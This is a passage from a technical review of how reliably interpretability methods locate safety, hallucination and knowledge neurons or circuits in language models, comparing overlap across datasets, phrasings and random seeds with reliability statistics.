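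### Neurons that also serve harmless requests

Subtracting the neurons that SafeNeuron also selects on harmless instructions lowers the overlap from about 0.6 to below 0.2, so it must remove most of the neurons common to all ten safety sets. For Llama-3-8B, suppose the union of the ten sets contains 100 neurons, of which 58 are in every set. If the subtraction removes x of these 58 and no others, the new overlap is (58 − x)/(100 − x), which equals 0.19 when x is about 48. If it also removes neurons outside the 58, x must be larger. At least 83% of the neurons common to all ten sets are therefore also selected on harmless instructions. The same calculation gives at least 88% for Llama-2-7B, 85% for Mistral-7B and 82% for Qwen2.5-7B.

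SafeNeuron's stability therefore comes largely from neurons that are not specific to safety. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a retitled version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, also reports significant overlap between the neurons involved in safety training and those involved in helpfulness training.

The subtraction may remove too much. A model must process the meaning of a request before refusing it, as Li, Su and colleagues point out, so a neuron used for reading all requests may be necessary for refusal. This is a reasonable argument that these neurons contribute to refusal, but a developer who wants to freeze or edit safety neurons without affecting anything else needs neurons that are specific to safety.

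The subtraction also lowers overlap through a purely statistical effect, because it removes many of the units that rank high on every query and leaves those nearer the cutoff, which are the most likely to change from one dataset to the next. Some safety-specific neurons could therefore exist even though SafeNeuron cannot identify them reliably. Li, Su and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also suggest that safety may depend on different components for different inputs, or that other neurons may take over when a developer freezes the selected ones.

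### A method with 90% overlap

Neuron Selective Tuning (NeST) is a safety training method that updates only selected neurons. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (*NeST*, 2026) used it to reduce the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 44.5% to 1.1% across ten text-only models.

To find the neurons, they record each neuron's highest activation over a prompt's tokens and train a linear probe in each layer to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They then select the neurons whose probe weights are, by default, more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean. Like Li, Zhang and colleagues, they count the gate and up values of the MLP block separately.

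Each stability test changed one condition. The dataset test took its harmful prompts from either CatHarmfulQA or a dataset by the group LLM-LAT, and kept the benign prompts and the probe's configuration the same. The other test changed only the random seed for training the probe. The table converts each Jaccard index J to the shared fraction D.

| Model | New harmful dataset, J | D | New probe seed, J | D |
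|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.908 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.949 | 0.97 | 0.876 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.839 | 0.91 | 0.633 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.933 | 0.97 | 0.674 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.893 | 0.94 | 0.735 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.917 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.843 | 0.91 | 0.859 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.937 | 0.97 | 0.694 | 0.82 |
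| Qwen3-14B | 0.915 | 0.96 | 0.831 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.902 | 0.95 | 0.768 | 0.87 |

The index for a change of dataset exceeds 0.90 in six of the ten models. Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that NeST finds neurons for recognizing harm in general, rather than neurons specific to one dataset.

In nine of the ten models, however, changing the harmful dataset altered the selection less than changing the probe's seed. This is probably because the dataset test kept the seed fixed as part of the probe's configuration. If a layer has more neurons than there are prompts, many weightings separate the two classes equally well, and training tends to end at one near its random starting point. Two probes with the same seed start from the same point, which may partly explain why they agree. Another team would use both a new dataset and a new seed, so its overlap would probably be below the 0.77 for a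 new seed alone.

The fixed benign prompts are another hidden facet. A contrast between two groups of prompts has sampling error from both, and reusing one group makes its share of the error look like signal. Suppose a contrast score has a reliability of 0.70 when a team redraws both groups, and each group contributes half of the error. If the team kept the benign group fixed, two runs would correlate at 0.85.

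A fixed benign set can also build the same bias into every run. NeST's benign prompts all come from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions. If these are longer or more technical than the harmful requests, a neuron that responds to that difference will receive a large weight with either harmful dataset. *Tripwire* (2026), which presents a competing method for finding safety neurons, similarly argues that a neuron with a large probe weight may be merely correlated with harm. It adds that methods relying on these weights do not control the proportion of false selections or separate safety-specific neurons from generally important ones.

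NeST's training works, but that doesn't show whether NeST selects the right neurons. Lowering the cutoff from three standard deviations to two, which admits more neurons, reduced average jailbreak success from 1.1% to 0.54%. Raising it to four increased jailbreak success to 3.7%. Neurons just below the default cutoff are therefore useful too. Training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the selection contributes.

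### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent gap between SafeNeuron's 0.48 to 0.62 and NeST's 0.90 comes from comparing overlap across ten sets with overlap across two. By the same formulas as before, an average pairwise index of 0.90 is compatible with a ten-way overlap of about 0.51 to 0.83. On Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, NeST's two sets share 91% of their members, and SafeNeuron's average pair shares between 80% and 95%. The two studies' figures before the subtraction do not contradict each other.

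The size of the selected sets doesn't explain NeST's high overlap either. In a variant where each selected neuron has its own update, Behrouzi and colleagues trained about 1.4 million parameters in Llama-3.2-1B. At 2,048 weights per neuron, that is roughly 700 of 262,144 candidate neurons, or 0.3%. Sets that small would have negligible overlap by chance, and their size would normally make a high overlap harder to achieve.

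The conflict is more serious after the neurons for harmless requests are removed from SafeNeuron's sets. NeST looks for neurons that distinguish harmful from benign prompts, so its sets ought to resemble these reduced sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reduced sets have an average shared fraction between 0.50 and 0.91, and the upper limit requires the unlikely case that nearly every neuron outside the core is missing from just one set. However, a contrast is not equivalent to a subtraction because, as *Tripwire* objects, a neuron that matters for all text can keep a large probe weight if it is somewhat more active on harmful prompts.

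Three explanations for the remaining difference are possible. NeST's fixed seed and benign prompts may inflate its overlap, SafeNeuron's requirement that a unit rank high on every query may lower its overlap, or probes may be the more reliable method. One experiment could distinguish between them by running NeST's selection on the ten datasets of Li, Su and colleagues, with new benign prompts and a new seed each time, and reporting the overlap for every pair of datasets.

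Until someone does this, NeST's 0.90 is best read as the stability of one part of an otherwise fixed procedure. Low overlap also wouldn't prove that the neurons are useless for protecting a model. Li, Su and colleagues measured which units the methods select, but not how well those selections work. They note that earlier studies disagree on whether freezing such units keeps a model safe during later training.

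### Five checks on hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues re-examined the hallucination neurons reported by Gao and colleagues, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They took 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web users). Each model answered every question ten times. They labelled a question faithful if all ten answers were correct and hallucinated if none were, and dropped the rest. A sparse probe then predicted the label from each neuron's contribution to its layer's output.

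They propose five checks for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour, and suggest a cut-off for most of them. The first three use one dataset at a time.

| Check, Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean Jaccard index across five bootstrap resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
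| Selected neurons that also rank at the top of a dense probe | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The bootstrap indices convert to coefficients of 0.64, 0.82 and 0.62. These values are imprecise because five resamples form only ten pairs and the sets are tiny. If two sets of four neurons differ in one member, their index is 0.60, and if they differ in two, it is 0.33. The resamples also share a parent dataset, so agreement between fresh samples could be lower.

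The fourth check compares the effect of suppressing the selected neurons with that of suppressing random ones. The fifth measures overlap between datasets and between models:

| Sets compared | Shared neurons | Jaccard index | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ, Gemma | 4 | 0.286 | 0.44 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open, Gemma | 1 | 0.077 | 0.14 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open, Gemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
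| TriviaQA in Gemma and BioASQ in MedGemma | 3 | 0.231 | 0.38 |

With 348,160 candidates, even one shared neuron is very unlikely by chance. The p-value for the four neurons selected with both TriviaQA and BioASQ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. This rules out random selection, but reliability can be low even when the p-value is tiny, and at least half of each set changes with the dataset.

Part of that change would occur even without a new dataset. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates how strongly two measurements would correlate if neither contained error, by dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This gives 0.44/√(0.64 × 0.82), or about 0.6, for TriviaQA and BioASQ, and about 0.2 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open. These figures are rough because there are so few neurons, but they suggest that both probe instability and real differences between datasets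 reduce the overlap.

Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the best candidate for a hallucination neuron that persists across datasets. It appears in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ, though no neuron appears in all three of Gemma's sets. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating neuron 4146 alone, but they did not do so.

### How a sparse probe chooses between similar neurons

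The high correlations explain much of the instability. A sparse probe minimizes its prediction error plus λ × Σ|w|, where the w's are its weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons have identical activations. The prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights, and so does the penalty if the weights have the same sign. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are therefore equally good, and which one the researcher gets depends on the details of the fitting program. A dense probe instead penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first two choices and 0.5 for the even split, so it divides the weight evenly between the neurons.

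Real neurons are rarely identical, and then the sample decides. The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, where the same L1 penalty is known as the lasso. Let two standardized neurons have a correlation of ρ with each other and correlations of c₁ and c₂ with the label, with c₁ the larger. The lasso drops the second neuron whenever

c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ) × (c₁ − λ)

If ρ is 0.98, c₁ is 0.50 and λ is 0.40, a difference of just 0.002 between the two neurons' correlations with the label is enough for the lasso to drop the weaker one. Suppose that both true correlations are 0.50. In a sample of 400 responses, the difference between the observed correlations has a standard error of about 0.01, five times that margin. The lasso will therefore keep only one neuron in about 84% of samples, and either is equally likely to be the one kept. Two research teams could report different neurons without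 either team making a mistake.

When two neurons are equally informative, a larger sample helps only if it brings the standard error well below the margin of 0.002, which here would take more than 10,000 responses. The problem is worse when a neuron is closely correlated with many others instead of one. The elastic net, a penalty that combines absolute values and squares, tends to keep correlated neurons together, but the resulting list is longer.

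In the correlation check, two neurons that both respond to hallucination will correlate across a dataset that mixes hallucinated and faithful answers, even if they are unrelated within each group. With groups of equal size, if each neuron's average differs between the groups by three within-group standard deviations, this alone produces a correlation of 0.69. A classifier could still use one neuron in place of the other, but they need not belong to the same mechanism. Computing the correlations within each group would show whether the neurons are related beyond their shared response to hallucination.

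### Suppression compared with random neurons

Cavus and colleagues tested the selected neurons' causal influence by setting their activations to zero or doubling them on 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds. They also suppressed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

| Share of answers correct | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons suppressed |
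|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA, 9 neurons | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ, 7 neurons | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce. However, the significance tests compare suppression of the selected neurons with the unchanged model (p below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma), not with suppression of random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of about five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from the selected neurons. Because random suppression moves accuracy by roughly as much as targeted suppression, results for many random sets are needed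 to judge whether the selected neurons stand out.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons cause hallucination, one might expect suppressing them to raise accuracy, but it fell in both models. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that the scoring counts explicit refusals as wrong answers, so a model that became more cautious would appear less accurate. Another is that any disturbance of these neurons slightly damages the model. Cavus and colleagues did not test general abilities after the intervention and say they cannot rule this explanation out.

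### Prediction without shared neurons

The named neurons differ, but the probes still work on each other's datasets. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one (0.5 is chance).

| Probe trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
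| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes share no selected neurons, yet the NQ-Open probe reaches 0.809 on BioASQ. A defender of hallucination neurons can therefore argue that low overlap does not count against them, because each probe detects the same underlying signal through a different small set of neurons.

This is mathematically plausible. Suppose that many neurons carry one signal plus independent noise, so that any two correlate at 0.7. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the sum of five of them correlates with the sum of five entirely different ones at

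5 × 0.7 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.92

The two sets do not overlap (their Jaccard index is zero), but they yield almost the same predictions. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of circuits carried over to new data but their edges did not.

The reply succeeds for detection, within limits. Transfer from BioASQ is weak, with AUROCs of 0.626 and 0.646. The probes' ranking of responses also transfers better than their decision thresholds. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and faithful responses, was about 0.50 for the BioASQ probe on both other datasets, which is no better than guessing. The NQ-Open probe reached only 0.540 on BioASQ, despite an AUROC of 0.809. A team that moved such a monitor to a new domain would have to recalibrate it with labelled examples from that domain. The labels also separate questions the model always answers correctly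 from those it never does, so a probe may partly be detecting question difficulty, which would also transfer between datasets.

This reply undercuts the localization claim. If any of several groups of neurons can serve as the detector, the evidence supports a claim about a shared signal, not about the nine neurons that one probe happened to select. Cavus and colleagues make the same distinction and propose a stronger control to test it, which is to suppress unselected neurons that correlate highly with the selected ones. If this has the same effect on the model's answers as suppressing the selected neurons, the finding applies to the whole correlated group. If only suppressing the selected neurons has an effect, the finding is specific to them, even though a probe cannot identify them reliably.

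## Variation from the wording of prompts

Changing the dataset alters both topics and phrasing. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to rephrase prompts while keeping their content fixed. Factual recall suits this test well because a researcher can ask for the same fact in many ways without changing the correct answer.

### Keeping only the stable neurons

Dai and colleagues used rewording to help find knowledge neurons, the few neurons they consider responsible for recalling a fact. Their prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of sentence patterns with about nine phrasings per relation, such as "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]". They scored every neuron of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, separately on each phrasing and kept the neurons that scored highly on more than a set percentage of the phrasings. They started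 with a threshold of 70% and adjusted it in steps of five points.

This filter relies on Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that all phrasings of a fact share the neurons that express it, while neurons that respond to grammar or particular words differ between phrasings, provided the phrasings are diverse enough. If this holds, a neuron that scores highly on only one phrasing is a false positive.

The selected neurons cannot be used to judge whether localization is stable under rewording, because they were selected for their stability. That would require examining the neurons that the filter removed, or how far the percentage had to fall before enough neurons remained.

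The filter also keeps neurons that respond to anything else the phrasings have in common. Every phrasing about Ireland's capital contains the word "Ireland" and has the answer "Dublin", so a neuron that responds to the country's name or favours city names in general could pass. Dai and colleagues compared the neurons for different facts and found about four per fact. Two facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, so general-purpose neurons were rare. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23, or roughly 30% of each set, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to the relation rather than the individual fact.

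*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The filter was supposed to remove neurons that carry grammatical information, but it kept these because the prompts had grammatical number in common. A neuron that passes the filter therefore responds to something the prompts share, which need not be a fact.

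Niu and colleagues also proposed a measure of agreement between prompts that needs no cutoff. They scale each prompt's list of attribution scores to length 1, place the n lists side by side in a matrix, and compute

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. If every pair of lists has the same similarity c (the cosine of the angle between them), then σ₁² is 1 + (n − 1)c and R² equals c. Most neurons have scores near zero, so this cosine is close to an ordinary correlation. For n phrasings of one fact, R² would therefore approximate the reliability of scores from a single phrasing. It has two weaknesses as a reliability coefficient. A few neurons with very large scores can dominate it, and it can exceed the average similarity when some phrasings agree much better than others.

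### How often phrasings of a fact agree

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption behind the filter. They took 27,610 facts from ParaRel and found the neurons for each phrasing separately in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They did this with three localization methods, namely the one by Dai and colleagues and two later variants of integrated gradients. For each fact they computed

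consistency score = (neurons selected for at least two phrasings) / (neurons selected for at least one phrasing)

A stricter version would count only neurons selected for every phrasing. They relaxed this requirement so that a localization error on one phrasing would not remove a neuron from the count. They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1.

| Model | Facts inconsistent by all three methods | Mean score, consistent facts | Mean score, inconsistent facts |
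|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.03 |

The percentages depend on the cutoff. When an algorithm set the cutoff for Llama 3 at about 0.08, the share of inconsistent facts fell to 70%. The mean scores are more informative. Even for the "consistent" facts in Llama 3, more than 80% of the selected neurons appeared under only one phrasing. The agreement between the three methods is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because all three integrate gradients and probably share some errors.

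The consistency score doesn't convert to an intraclass correlation. That coefficient depends on how many neurons an average pair of phrasings shares, but the score counts a neuron that appears under two phrasings the same as one that appears under all of them. Suppose a fact has ten phrasings. If every selected neuron appears under exactly two of them, the score is a perfect 1.0, yet an average pair of phrasings shares 11% of its neurons. If half of the neurons appear under all ten phrasings and the other half under one each, the score is 0.5, although an average pair shares 91%.

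A low score does set an upper limit on the overlap. For k phrasings and a score of C, the shared fraction D for an average pair is highest when every repeated neuron appears under all the phrasings, which gives

D ≤ kC / (1 + (k − 1)C)

With nine phrasings, the shared fraction can be at most 0.50 when the score is 0.1. For inconsistent facts, where the average score is 0.03, the limit is 0.22. For consistent facts in Llama 3, the average scores give limits of 0.63 to 0.68. The true fractions are probably much lower, because few repeated neurons are likely to appear under all nine phrasings.

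All these figures describe single prompts. A fact has one subject and one answer, so a researcher cannot average over topics within a phrasing, as one can when studying refusal. Chen, Cao and colleagues also had no baseline for how much the selected neurons change when a prompt changes trivially, such as by gaining a comma. An average over many phrasings could still be fairly reliable. If scores from one phrasing had a reliability of 0.20, the Spearman-Brown formula would give 0.69 for the mean of nine phrasings.

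### Editing the neurons of one phrasing

Chen, Cao and colleagues also tested whether the differences between phrasings matter causally. They tried to erase a fact by zeroing the weights of the neurons selected for one phrasing, then measured how well the erasure worked on that phrasing and on the others.

| Model | Type of fact | Success on the same phrasing | Success on other phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
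| GPT-2 | Consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | Consistent | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 |

In Llama 3, erasure carried over fully to the other phrasing for consistent facts and hardly at all for inconsistent ones (0.30 against 0.04). Weak edits cannot explain the difference, because erasure on the original phrasing worked slightly better for inconsistent facts. Scoring errors probably don't explain it either. If two phrasings gave noisy versions of the same set of neurons, editing either version should affect both phrasings about equally.

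Editing the neurons of all phrasings together raised success on other phrasings to 0.40 for inconsistent facts in Llama 3, but damaged the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, compared with 5% after editing the neurons of one phrasing.

A third way of selecting neurons worked better. Chen, Cao and colleagues gave each neuron the score

0.7 × (mean over phrasings) − 0.3 × (standard deviation over phrasings)

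and edited those with the highest scores. Success on other phrasings was then 0.30 for inconsistent facts, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Even an inconsistent fact therefore seems to have some neurons that matter under several phrasings, which a separate cutoff for each phrasing can miss. However, the phrasings used to test the edit had also contributed to the score, so this result doesn't show how well the edit would work on a new phrasing.

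Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, a view they call query localization. They propose that attention selects the neurons that suit each query. In support, they found that suppressing strong attention scores reduced the activation of the neurons identified for a query but hardly changed the activation of those identified for other phrasings. This is fairly weak evidence for selection. The method had left out most of those other neurons because they contributed little to the query, so their activation might have stayed the same for many reasons.

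### Circuits for different sentence templates

Wu and colleagues compared prompts that share a wording, which the study of facts did not do. They separately identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts written in different templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise from using single prompts would have lowered the overlap everywhere, so it cannot explain this pattern.

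These templates have different sentence structures, so they are not paraphrases of each other. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the second word determines the form of the next verb, so the model has to carry information across several words. In "The teachers the parent", the last word determines the verb's form. The two prompts require different computations, so a model would probably not use identical circuits for them. This difference may also explain the split into two groups.

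A second experiment used templates that are closer to rewordings. Wu and colleagues studied small models trained on code. The models had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the templates placed the string in contexts such as a print statement, a function call or a loop. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The mean Jaccard index between templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a comparable sparse model, in which most weights are zero. Corrected for chance, these values are about 0.51 and 0.45. On another task, which depended on whether a branch of code began with "else" or "elif", the corrected value was about 0.54 in both models. These averages also include differences between individual prompts, so they probably overstate the effect of the template.

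Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They add that an intervention that works on known templates could fail on a new one. Their results support the second claim better than the first. If all the verb-agreement templates fall into two groups, the model may have only a few circuits that each serve many templates. Evaluating the first claim would require knowing whether new templates keep adding groups.

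### Paraphrased datasets

Méloux and colleagues found much higher agreement when they replaced the prompts in a dataset with paraphrases and repeated the whole circuit search. The mean Jaccard index was 0.799, compared with 0.561 under bootstrap resampling. A Jaccard index of 0.799 converts to an intraclass correlation of about 0.89. Taken at face value, these figures imply that rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them does.

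A grammar-based program generates the verb-agreement prompts, so Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase them, and the paraphrase average covers two tasks instead of three. The missing task does not explain the gap. For the five combinations of model and task that appear in every condition, the mean index is 0.43 for bootstrap resamples, 0.75 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Leaving out verb agreement widens the gap because its circuits were unusually stable under the bootstrap.

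A more serious problem is that the circuits differ in quality. On the indirect-object task, the two Llama models' bootstrap circuits were poor, but their circuits from paraphrased prompts gave a different answer from the full model on only 16% and 18% of inputs. Newly generated datasets produced circuits about as good as those from paraphrases, so these datasets are a fairer baseline than bootstrap samples.

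| Task | Model | Jaccard index, new datasets | Jaccard index, paraphrases | Circuit error, new datasets | Circuit error, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
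| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Paraphrases average higher than new datasets only because of the instruction-tuned Llama on the greater-than task. Without that row, the means are 0.81 for new datasets and 0.79 for paraphrases. On this evidence, rewording the prompts reduces agreement about as much as generating new ones.

This result can be reconciled with the near-zero overlap between groups of templates. Méloux and colleagues averaged each edge's score over a dataset before selecting a circuit, while Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt. If each dataset mixes many paraphrases, the effects of individual paraphrases largely cancel, so two datasets can yield similar circuits even though single paraphrases would not. Both teams studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits from single prompts also depended on the template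 in that task, but circuits from paraphrased datasets had a Jaccard index of 0.89.

The lack of paraphrase results for verb agreement matters more for this comparison, because that task showed the clearest split between templates. Méloux and colleagues also used only prompts of the form "The [noun]" for verb agreement, so even their bootstrap results don't cover other sentence structures.

### Stable neurons that are not specific to a fact

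An analysis can also find the same neurons for different phrasings of a fact because some neurons matter for almost any prompt. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used ordinary Wikipedia text to identify 27 "routing" neurons among the 3,072 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Their activity tracks how predictable the next word is, and they mostly adjust general features of the prediction.

Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 prompts about different facts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts.

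A rule that keeps any neuron found in 70% of the lists would keep those eight neurons, even though the prompts are about different facts. Because of these neurons alone, two prompts about different facts share at least five of their top 20 neurons on average. A researcher who compared only phrasings of the same fact could mistake this overlap for evidence that the neurons store the fact.

When Balogh set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons promote common words such as "the", while the fact itself reaches the last layer through attention. The increase in probability is puzzling because zeroing a single neuron with a high positive integrated-gradients score should lower it. Perhaps the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or the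 effects of single neurons are not additive.

Balogh's finding covers only one layer of one small model. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found that facts about different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, and that suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. Balogh's result therefore doesn't show that knowledge neurons are generally unspecific, though it shows why a study of rewording needs a comparison with other facts.

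Generalizability theory provides a way to make that comparison. Suppose a team scores the same neurons on several facts, with several phrasings of each. Let σ²(n) be the variance in the neurons' averages over all facts, σ²(nf) the variance due to neurons that matter more for some facts than others, and σ²(e) the remaining variance, including the effect of wording on individual neurons. Scores from two single phrasings then have these expected correlations:

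r_same = (σ²(n) + σ²(nf)) / (σ²(n) + σ²(nf) + σ²(e)) for phrasings of the same fact

r_diff = σ²(n) / (σ²(n) + σ²(nf) + σ²(e)) for phrasings of different facts

The reliability of the part that is specific to a fact is

σ²(nf) / (σ²(nf) + σ²(e)) = (r_same − r_diff) / (1 − r_diff)

If the three components are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, then two phrasings of the same fact correlate at 0.60, but the fact-specific reliability is 0.20. The formula has the same form as the correction for chance, but it subtracts the agreement between different facts instead of the agreement between random selections.

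This correction matters for circuits too. As Wu and colleagues made the code models sparser, the circuits for different templates of the quotation-mark task overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to a similar level. The added overlap may therefore come from edges used in many tasks, and there is little sign that the model merged its template circuits into one.

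### Measurement error or real dependence

The effects of wording can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that they are measurement error. On this view, a behaviour has one set of neurons, each phrasing identifies that set imperfectly, and averaging over more phrasings identifies it more accurately. This is consistent with the success of Chen, Cao and colleagues' combined score and with the good agreement between paraphrased datasets.

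Under the second interpretation, the model uses different neurons for different wordings. The failure of erasure to carry over between phrasings and the split between groups of templates both support this view. If so, averaging over phrasings could favour neurons that are not the most important under any wording.

For example, suppose a model refuses harmful questions through one group of 50 neurons and harmful instructions through a separate group of 50. Averaging over both wordings halves the measured effect of each of these 100 neurons. A neuron with 60% of their full effect under both wordings would then rank above all of them, even though 50 other neurons matter more under each wording.

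A researcher can tell the interpretations apart by comparing pairs of phrasings. If phrasings give noisy estimates of the same set of neurons, all pairs should overlap about equally, and ablating the neurons found with one phrasing should affect the others. If the mechanisms differ, the overlaps should fall into groups, and ablation should carry over only within a group. This test needs several prompts in each wording, because otherwise noise from single prompts looks like an effect of wording. The evidence so far comes from separate studies. Wu and colleagues found such groups for edges, and Chen, Cao and colleagues found that ablation carried over poorly for neurons.

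Whether to treat wording as a random or a fixed facet depends on the claim, not on whether the effects of wording are error or real. The claim that fifty neurons drive refusal however the user phrases the request treats wording as random. A real dependence on wording then counts against the claim as much as noise does, because either one stops the result from carrying over to a new phrasing. If researchers treat wording as fixed, they can report a separate set of neurons for each template, and each set may be very reliable.

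Wu and colleagues suggest another approach, defining a task as all the prompts that engage the same circuit. The circuit would then be stable across the task by definition, much as knowledge neurons are stable after the filter. This would be useful only if researchers could predict which prompts belong to the task without first finding their circuits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

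If wording is random, the team also has to decide how different the phrasings should be. Niu and colleagues criticize evaluations that call an edit general because it carries over from one template to another. They propose stricter tests, such as replacing "toothache" with "tooth pain", or reversing "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" to "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". Edits made with ROME, a widely used method for changing a fact in a model's weights, failed both kinds of test.

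Light paraphrases and changes of sentence structure can have very different effects, so a study can estimate them separately, with paraphrases nested within structures. Suppose that, of the neuron-by-wording component of 0.25 in the invented refusal example, 0.20 comes from sentence structure and 0.05 from paraphrases within a structure. If a team tests five paraphrases of one structure with four samples of topics, the relative error variance is 0.05/5 + 0.10/4 + 0.25/20 = 0.0475. The generalizability coefficient is then 0.60/0.6475, or 0.93, for new paraphrases of that structure, but only 0.40/0.6475, or 0.62, for new structures. Using five different structures instead would raise the coefficient for new structures to 0.82 without any extra runs.

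## Variation from random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a computation. A neuron-level finding can depend on seeds at three stages.

| Seed | What it changes | What stays the same | How to compare two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or sampling step | The probe's starting weights or the prompts drawn | The model and its neurons | Directly, neuron by neuron |
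| Sparse autoencoder | The dictionary of features | The model and its neurons | After matching features |
| Model training | Every weight in the model | The architecture and usually the training data | After matching neurons, or through properties of whole models |

Probe seeds are the simplest case because neuron 812 is the same neuron in every run, so a team can treat the seed as another crossed facet. The seed's effect can be large, as it was for NeST, but the team can remedy it with little compute by fitting the probe with ten seeds and averaging the weights.

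### Neurons nested in training runs

Because an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, their order doesn't matter. Swapping neurons 812 and 2,146 in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the model computes. *Model Merging* (2026) gives these reorderings as a major reason two networks that learned the same function can have very different weights. Independent runs often learn essentially the same features in a layer, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), and the initial weights determine which neuron learns which feature.

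Neuron numbers therefore mean nothing across training runs. Neurons are nested in runs, and the score of neuron n in run r is

X(n:r) = μ + ν(r) + ν(n:r)

where the colon means "within". The crossed model had a separate term ν(n) for a neuron's lasting average. That term is missing here because no neuron occurs in more than one run, so more data cannot separate what is typical of a neuron from what is peculiar to the run.

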